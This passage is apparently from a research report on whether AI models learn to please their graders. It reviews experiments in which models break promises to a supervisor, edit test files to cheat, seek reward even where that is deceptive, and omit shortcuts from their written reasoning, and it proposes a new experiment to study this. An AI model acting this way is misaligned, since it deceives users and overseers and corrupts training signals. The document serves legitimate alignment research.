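Højmark and colleagues set aside the question of ultimate motives and measured how much a model's beliefs about a grader control its behavior. They instilled these beliefs by training models on about 4,600 invented documents for each authority's preference, because capable models often don't believe that preferences stated in a prompt are the grader's real ones. In one transcript, a model given such a prompt sided with the user because it reasoned that the real graders would reward this.

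The results of training a model to hold a single belief are also ambiguous. A model that learns the grader likes list comprehensions and starts writing them may be doing so to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, in a model they had trained to serve OpenAI's leadership. EU law favored comprehensions, according to the model's documents, so it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions.

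They solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while a rival authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy reads the reverse. If $R$ is how often the feature appears in a copy's work, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here is how three imaginary policies would score when the feature is list comprehensions and the rival authority is the users.

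| | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed habit | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Follows users | 35% | 85% | −50 points |
| Follows the grader | 85% | 35% | +50 points |

A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a large one. It could mean that the model has a fixed habit, that the two authorities influence it equally, or that it never recalled the documents.

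For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting. A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move many points, and log-odds correct for this. A rise from 5% to 15% counts as 1.21, while one from 45% to 55% counts as 0.40.

Besides comprehensions, the features were single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that the model should care little about, fictional EU regulations. Each of the four o3 checkpoints had 36 trained copies, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

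### What the gap revealed

During o3's training, the grader's influence rose more on some tasks than on others. The rise was clear on short Python exercises and on a task involving a promise, whichever authority opposed the grader. It was smaller, and sometimes absent, on longer programming exercises and on a set of moral dilemmas combined with coding. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that models recall the documents less often in some settings. They checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the rise.

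Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
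| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often without documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. Documents that said the opposite made it mostly honest. It acted as though it already assumed that completion was what counted. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

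In one transcript, which the researchers chose for illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and broke it. It put the verdict of the program it imagined as its grader ahead of the leadership's stated wishes.

The study also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Unit tests assigned the reward, and both models learned to edit the test files. On short Python exercises, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to do what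 graders reward along with the cheating.

This may be the study's most useful result for the report's central question, because the grader is known. Reward-seeking increased when programs assigned the reward, so it doesn't require a model judge. But the tests were easy to tamper with, and no comparable model learned to cheat a judge, so the result can't show which kind of grader has the larger effect.

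To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to favor users, one to favor the grader and one to favor OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified all three correctly, with an 81-point gap between the grader and users for the copy trained to favor the grader. But on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to favor users still leaned slightly toward the grader, though less than the original model had. The researchers attribute this to weak training of a model that already favored graders.

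### Objections to the measurement

A reader of the study pointed out that the published transcripts are hand-picked, as their captions state. The aggregate figures are less vivid but withstand this objection. On tests designed to measure reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts. The same reader found it odd that OpenAI's leadership would have a strict policy on quotation marks, which might lead a model to discount the leadership's wishes. But if later checkpoints had discounted them more, they should also have favored the leadership less relative to users as training went on, and that balance changed relatively little.

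The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already prepared for release, still favored the grader. This suggests that preparing a model for release doesn't always remove the tendency.

A harder problem is that training on documents may change a model's beliefs only shallowly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, and then on coding problems with faulty tests that the model could pass by cheating. The documents were meant to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which learning one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave worse in unrelated situations, but they did not. If the beliefs in the grader study were similarly shallow, the measured gaps probably understate how much the models' real beliefs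 about graders matter. Shallow beliefs could not easily produce a large gap where none existed.

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the recipe doesn't suit it. They also expect the method to weaken as models get better at recognizing invented documents. Their evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model, measured mostly on short programming tasks.

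The checkpoints switched between quotation mark styles according to what they had read about the grader. This is hard to explain if, as some people suspect, models talk about graders only to excuse what they were going to do anyway, since a model has no prior tendency to use single quotes that would need excusing. That suspicion could explain some of the broken promises, because a model already set on finishing its task could use the grader's approval as an excuse.

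### A program with a judge's tastes

The documents describe an automated code grader that OpenAI supposedly uses in training with verifiable rewards. None of them describe a model judge, so the study can't show whether models give more weight to a judge's score than to a program's. It also doesn't compare the effects of training against each kind of grader, since the mix used in the o3 run is unknown.

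The fictional grader is also an unusual verifier because it gives higher scores to code in a favored style. In one of the invented documents, a screencast script, graders take consistent use of comprehensions as a sign of expertise. Ordinary unit tests can't favor a style, because a loop and a comprehension that build the same list both pass. A program could count comprehensions, but treating them as a sign of expertise is something a judge might do. The models may have represented this grader as a program, as a reader with preferences, or as whatever assigns the score. If they represented it as whatever assigns the score, the distinction between judges and programs may matter little to a model that has already learned to seek reward.

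The auditing game is partly similar, since its documents described reward models and the model also acted on its beliefs about them. But Anthropic trained that model to exploit its graders, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

### Reward-seeking where grading is salient

The grader gap is specific to a setting, so a model that sides with graders in coding exercises may not do so elsewhere. *RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026) offers an explanation that builds on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In that account, a language model learns from its training text to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Betley argues that reinforcement learning then splits this character, so that in each context the model adopts whichever persona tends to earn reward there.

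If some coding environments reward cheating, training on them pushes the model toward two lessons: that cheating is acceptable in general, and that it is acceptable in situations like this one. Other environments that penalize cheating cancel the general lesson but leave much of the narrower one intact. The model ends up behaving well in conversation but cheating on hard coding tasks. A persona in this sense includes values and also beliefs, such as the belief that the current environment is only a simulation.

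Betley ran no new experiments for the essay. The best evidence for such a split comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which a reply to *RL creates split personas* quotes at length. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large, varied collection of real reward hacks. The model did what it believed would earn a high reward in the current episode, even if this was harmful, deceptive or plainly against the user's wishes. Anthropic likened it to Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading. It showed no emergent misalignment, seemed unaware of its own tendency to cheat, and did not cover for itself when Anthropic used it to monitor for reward hacking.

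The model also appeared aligned where seeking reward and behaving well called for the same action, but this is weaker evidence because a reward-seeker would, by definition, look aligned there too. The informative cases are those where the two call for different actions and nothing suggests grading. The experiment started from known hacks, so it is a guide to what heavy exposure to exploitable graders, whether programs or judges, can do, not to what a typical training run does.

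Split personas and grader-pleasing are different explanations, though they often predict the same behavior. On the grader-pleasing account, a single character works out what each grader wants. Betley doubts that this explains everything, because a model trained to answer in one word whenever the prompt contains "banana" would hardly need to imagine a grader who wants that. Schoen, who co-wrote the grader study, doesn't argue that grader-pleasing explains all bad behavior, and replied that the tendency to please graders varies with the setting. Schoen was also unsure what the persona account would have predicted in advance.

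Betley suggested an experiment that could tell them apart. Researchers would take a model that often reasons about graders and train it, with another model assigning the reward, to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. They would then ask it what the grader wants in such cases. If it answers correctly, it probably uses a concept of the grader's preferences. If it has learned the habit but can't connect the simple language to a grader, the habit account looks better.

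The essay's acknowledgments credit Johannes Treutlein with first suggesting that models might behave differently depending on whether they expect a program or a model judge to grade them. A persona account makes this plausible, because tasks graded by programs tend to look different from tasks graded by model judges. On that account, models would learn two sets of behavior without either becoming more reward-seeking. The experiment that steered Qwen toward automated grading came out of the same line of work, but it compared a program with a human.

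### If the grader were perfect

Højmark and colleagues argue that even if a grader always rewarded exactly what developers wanted, reward-seeking would still matter in situations where there is no grader or the grader no longer has leverage.

Suppose the coding agent learned to fix bugs thoroughly under such a grader. A user now asks it to repair the date function, mentioning that the code will run tonight on a private machine and nobody will review it. An agent that cares about the user's result still fixes the century rule. So does an agent with a habit of fixing the general rule, since the habit doesn't depend on who is watching. An agent that was thorough only because thoroughness scored well no longer has a reason to be thorough, and its training doesn't determine what it will do instead.

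Mallen thinks it more likely than not that a fitness-seeker would behave in deployment much as it did in training. One reason is that a model can rarely be sure nobody is grading it. If approval is worth 1 to the agent, only thorough work earns it, and the extra effort subtracts 0.1, the agent will work thoroughly as long as it thinks the chance of being graded is above 10%. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such models as notably safer than classic schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

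A model that expects a grader everywhere can mistake a real situation for training. Anthropic described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for its connections, although they were genuine. Betley suggests that training could encourage this. If hacking sometimes earns reward in training and never loses any, a model gains nothing by concluding that its surroundings are real. Even a grader that judged every training situation perfectly would be a poor guide in a real situation that the model mistook for training.

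Reward-seeking also makes the problem harder to detect and correct. A reward-seeking model will tend to do well on honesty tests, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training against bad behavior could change the model's beliefs about what graders reward in that kind of situation without changing its priorities.

The type of grader might also matter in a way that the three arguments about motives don't cover. Programs mostly grade tasks that look like exercises, with a clear goal and a definite result, so a model that learned to seek reward on them might do so only on similar tasks. Judges also grade advice, essays and conversation, which look much like everyday use. A model that learned to seek reward there would have few cues for when to stop. Anthropic found that written reasoning about graders is rare in environments meant to teach alignment or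 helpfulness. That is some reason to think this hasn't happened on a large scale, though models may have reasoned about graders without writing it down.

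## Experiments that could separate judged from verifiable rewards

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks, with rewards from a model judge in one arm and from a program in the other, and then measured grader awareness or reward-seeking. Some researchers have run the matched training but measured only accuracy, speed or quality. Others have measured grader awareness or reward-seeking, but in models trained without a matched comparison. Most of the parts for a combined experiment already exist.

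### The nearest matched comparisons

*Silence the Judge* (2026) compares GPT-4o as a judge with a rule-based check on two sets of mathematics problems. Both graders gave only 0 or 1, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but the results cover only accuracy and training speed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has stricter controls, with the same policy, optimizer, settings and random seeds in both arms, so only the reward differs. But its judge supplements a program instead of replacing it, adding a preference with a weight of 0.1 to the program's reward for correct, well-formatted answers.

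*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a bonus to answers that pass a program's check and that a judge scores above its own average. The bonus generally raised the measured quality of the answers, but the reward used the same quality prompt as the evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that prompt.

Yue and Vance come closest to the comparison needed here. They trained the same two models on the same questions with an answer key, with judges, or with an answer key that also rejected some right answers at random. They added enough random rejections to make the policies say "I don't know" as often as policies trained against strict judges did. With random rejections, Qwen lost 19% of the former capitals it had known and Llama lost 50%. With strict judges, Qwen lost 53% to 82% and Llama lost 89% to 98%. So some of the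 damage comes from the grader's inaccuracy, and much of the rest comes from the pattern of its mistakes.

They then replaced one judge with a grader that merely copied its rejections onto the training questions, and this grader produced the same refusals. This is expected because the training algorithm receives only scores. If a program returned exactly the scores that a judge would have given, the weight updates would be identical. A judge can therefore affect what a policy learns only through the pattern of its scores or through prompts that reveal who is grading.

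Programs can make systematic errors too. On one of the three question sets, a string-matching answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that an audit counted as right. Llama, trained with that key, refused 70% of new questions and ended up slightly worse than before training. If an experiment compared a judge with a program without measuring their errors, researchers could easily mistake the effect of one bad answer key for a difference between the two types of grader.

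Yue and Vance did not measure whether their policies represented the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking, including in two models trained against unit tests, but had no matching models trained against a judge.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed here, which nobody has run, would combine the matched training of Yue and Vance with the measurements of Højmark and colleagues.

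The tasks are short Python functions with hidden tests, which both kinds of grader can score. Each task also has a convention on which reasonable programmers differ, such as whether the function returns nothing or raises an error when its input is empty. The convention varies by task, and a clue in the task's layout, such as how the exercises are numbered, indicates which one applies. The clue shouldn't come from the user's own files, since a good programmer would follow those anyway.

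The program runs the hidden tests, which also check the convention. The judge reads the code without running it, alongside a rubric that contains the same requirements. Half of the policies get requests that state the convention, and the other half get requests that withhold it. The two graders and two kinds of request make four arms. Comparing the stated and withheld arms tests the withheld-criterion hypothesis.

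Both graders give only a pass or a fail. Otherwise the judge's finer scores would be a second difference between the arms. The judge can still reinforce differences among equally good answers, because it will wrongly fail some of them. Suppose it fails 10% of correct answers, independently of each other. In a group of eight correct answers, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

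so more than half of such groups would still change the policy, while an accurate program would leave all of them tied. A real judge's errors cluster, so the true share would be lower. A follow-up with scores from 0 to 9 could show how much finer scoring adds.

A fifth arm withholds the convention and uses the program with random errors added at the judge's rates. If the judge fails 10% of correct answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, the researchers flip the program's verdicts on 10% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) similarly flips a mathematics checker's verdicts at a chosen rate. A judge tends to give the same answer the same verdict each time, so the random errors should also be repeatable. Yue and Vance achieved this in one of their graders by computing a fixed number from each question and answer and accepting wrong answers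 whose number fell in a certain range. The judge's error rates will also change as the policy trained against it learns, so the researchers should measure them every 20 steps and adjust the program to match.

Random errors may have little effect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which covers rubric-based grading in three professional fields, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That would make it easier to keep the arms equally accurate, but it would not settle whether a policy learns about its grader from systematic errors, which is the reason for this arm. If the judge has a larger effect than the random errors, a further arm could use a program with a systematic gap, like the one in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that checked only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer.

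The sixth arm again withholds the convention and uses three judges, each scoring a third of the tasks. Each judge has a planted bias, like those of Wang and colleagues, toward one of three comment styles, and the project name in the prompt reveals which judge applies. Suppose each judge passes every correct answer in the style it is biased toward but fails 30% of correct answers in the other two. If a policy always uses the same style, 80% of its correct answers pass on average. Matching the style to the judge raises this to 100%, so identifying the judge adds 0.2 to the pass rate on correct answers.

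The project names appear in the prompts of all six arms, but they are related to grading only in this one. Every arm starts from the same model and runs for the same number of steps. Matching final accuracy is harder because the policies will learn at different speeds. The researchers could save a copy of each policy every 20 steps and compare the arms twice, first at equal steps and then at equal accuracy on the full hidden tests. If the arms differ at equal steps but not at equal accuracy, the difference may only reflect how good the policies are at the task.

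Each arm needs several runs, since whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on luck. Eight runs per arm would make 48 in total. Some will fail outright, as in Yue and Vance's experiment, where four of six Qwen runs with the faulty answer key ended with a policy that answered "I don't know" to everything. The researchers should decide before training how to count such runs.

### What to measure

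For *swapping the judge*, researchers can follow Yang and colleagues and have a judge not used in training score the same answers every 20 steps. They can then use the hidden tests to check which judge is right. In the arm with three judges, they can also swap the project name in the prompt and see whether the policy changes its comment style. A change would show that the policy uses the name as a clue, though three separate habits would produce the same change.

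*A truthful note* in the prompt tests whether a policy adapts to a new grader. The note says that an unfamiliar grader, which really will score the answer, prefers a style that no grader in training rewarded. A policy with fixed habits should ignore the note. But a policy might also follow it as it would any other instruction, so some prompts should attribute the same preference to someone with no role in grading, such as a colleague who archives the code. The experiment measures how much more the policy shifts toward the style when the preference is the grader's. A further version, in which the user asks for the opposite style, tests for reward-seeking and not just grader-modeling.

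Capable models may see through such notes, as GPT-5.5 did when Højmark and colleagues tried something similar. A truthful note removes one reason for suspicion but not all of them.

*The grader gap* should therefore carry more weight. The invented documents of Højmark and colleagues describe an automated code grader, which a policy trained against a judge might not connect with its own experience, so they would need rewriting. Documents that mention only "the grader" would suit policies trained against either a program or a judge, and versions that specify one or the other could show whether policies distinguish between them. The researchers should also check that each copy recalls its documents while it works on the tasks.

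This is probably the most expensive measurement. Training in two opposite beliefs for each of three features of style requires six copies of each policy, or 288 copies for 48 policies. Højmark and colleagues trained each of their copies on about 20 million tokens. The researchers could save money by measuring only the final policies.

Activation probes can test for grader awareness that the policy doesn't write down, but what they detect depends on the contrast used to build them. A commenter on *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compared that study's direction, which separates a grading script from a human evaluator, with several others. It had no similarity to a direction for merely mentioning grading, but a similarity of 0.54 to one that separates machines from people with no grading involved. A probe built from that contrast could therefore miss awareness of grading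 in general and respond to any mention of computers. The experiment needs one probe for the presence of any grader and another for the type of grader, both built from the starting model so that all arms use the same probes.

### What each position predicts

The table gives the predicted rise in the grader gap over training. The third position appears in its withheld-criterion form.

| Arm | Judges reward modeling the grader | Judges instill fixed habits | What matters is the withheld criterion |
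| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program, stated | Little | No prediction | Little |
| Program, withheld | Some, but less than with a judge | No prediction | Large |
| Judge, stated | Large, since the judge's biases remain hidden | Little | Little, unless its biases are a large hidden part |
| Judge, withheld | Larger still | Little, with habits tied to the layout of the task | Large, about the same as with a program |
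| Program with random errors, withheld | Less than with a judge | No prediction | About the same as with an accurate program |
| Three judges with clues, withheld | Largest of all | Little, with a separate habit for each project name | Large, and larger still if the judges' biases count as withheld |

In a simpler form of the third position, programs themselves encourage grader-modeling more than judges do. If so, the program arms should show more of it than the judge arms, whether or not the request states the convention.

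Let $P$ and $J$ stand for the average rise with a program and with a judge, and let the subscripts $s$ and $w$ stand for a stated and a withheld convention. The effect of the grader's type and the effect of withholding the convention are

$$\text{type} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(J_s - P_s) + (J_w - P_w)\right]$$

$$\text{withholding} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(P_w - P_s) + (J_w - J_s)\right]$$

Here is an invented set of results, in percentage points:

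| Arm | Invented rise in the grader gap |
| --- | --- |
| Program, stated | 4 |
| Program, withheld | 18 |
| Judge, stated | 9 |
| Judge, withheld | 25 |
| Program with random errors, withheld | 17 |
| Three judges with clues, withheld | 38 |

The effect of the grader's type is the average of 5 and 7, or 6 points. The effect of withholding the convention is the average of 14 and 16, or 15 points. If the rise typically varies by 8 points between runs of the same arm, then with eight runs per arm the margin of error on each effect is about 5.5 points. In this invented case, withholding the convention clearly matters. The grader's type probably matters too, but its margin of error only just excludes zero, and a careful researcher would want more runs before relying on it.

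Adding random errors to the program changed its result only from 18 points to 17, so inaccuracy alone did not make policies model their grader. The judge's result was 8 points higher than that of the program with random errors, with a margin of error of just under 8, which is weak evidence that the pattern in the judge's errors matters. The rise was 13 points larger with three judges and clues than with a single judge. That would be hard to explain if policies had learned only a habit for each project name, because the grader gap depends on beliefs from documents that never mention the projects.

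These numbers would support the withheld-criterion hypothesis, with a smaller additional effect from the judges, and would count against the view that judges instill only fixed habits. The habit view would look right if both judge arms had instead risen by 2 or 3 points while their scores fell sharply under a judge not used in training.

### Knowledge from before the experiment

Language models have read about graders before an experiment starts, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b favored the grader even then. Subtracting the gap measured before training corrects for this initial preference, but a model that already sides with the grader most of the time has less room to move further toward it. Using log-odds, as Højmark and colleagues do, helps with this problem.

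Prior knowledge could also blur the difference between the arms. Short Python exercises look like tasks graded by unit tests, so a policy trained against a judge might still reason as if there were hidden tests, as the late o3 checkpoint did before it broke its promise. Repeating the experiment with another kind of task, such as extracting facts from documents, would show how much the results depend on that association. Asking each trained policy what scored its work would also show this.

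Researchers could also vary the prior knowledge. Before training, they could give half of the starting copies documents about how graders work and the other half equally long documents on an unrelated subject. If the gap later rises more in the copies given documents about graders, that would support the argument that training amplifies reasoning the model already does.

### Prompts that give the grader away

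If the judge arm's prompts asked for "a well-written solution" and the program arm's prompts asked for "a correct solution", the wording could make the policies differ. The prompts in the Qwen steering experiment had this problem. The proposed experiment uses the same prompts for the program and the judge, and they don't mention a grader. When a prompt states the convention, it presents it as the user's requirement ("raise an error on empty input"), not as a grading rule. Prompts necessarily differ between the stated and withheld arms.

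Under the persona account in *RL creates split personas*, a policy could change its behavior when a project name changes just by switching characters, without modeling the grader. A note about an unfamiliar grader is a better test, because no character from training has earned reward by following that grader's preferences. The prompts that attribute the same preference to a colleague also help, because they look almost the same but carry no information about grading.

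### Results from small models

The design needs many runs, which small models make practical. Yue and Vance trained each policy in about three hours on a single modest GPU. But they used a penalty that kept the policies close to the starting model, and trained for only 120 steps, which may be too little for a policy to develop a general model of its grader. If an experiment of that size found no rise in the grader gap in any arm, that would be weak evidence about a model like o3.

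Larger experiments cost much more, mainly because of the judges. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and another four to run its reasoning judge, and 1,200 steps took around 120 hours. A reasonable compromise would be to run all six arms on a small model and repeat the four main ones on gpt-oss-120b, for which the grader gap has already detected the effects of training against unit tests. Finding that the effect of grader type grows with model size would be more informative than the value of the effect at either size.

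Even then, the results would apply mainly to short tasks with checkable answers. A judge may have more biases, and less predictable ones, when it reads a ten-page report than when it reads a ten-line function.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

Counting how often each policy mentions a grader in its written reasoning would take much less work, but training can change what a policy writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without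 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% increase. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at first and 80 later, so the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had become about 10% rarer.

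In the proposed experiment, showing the judge a policy's reasoning could create a false difference between the arms, because hidden tests don't use that reasoning. If the judge marked down answers whose reasoning speculated about graders, the policies trained against it would write less about graders than those trained against tests, which would look like evidence that judges instill habits. Both graders should therefore receive only the finished code. Policies may still leave their thoughts about graders unwritten, as Mythos 5 mostly did, so the researchers should use counts of written mentions only to supplement the grader gap and the probes.
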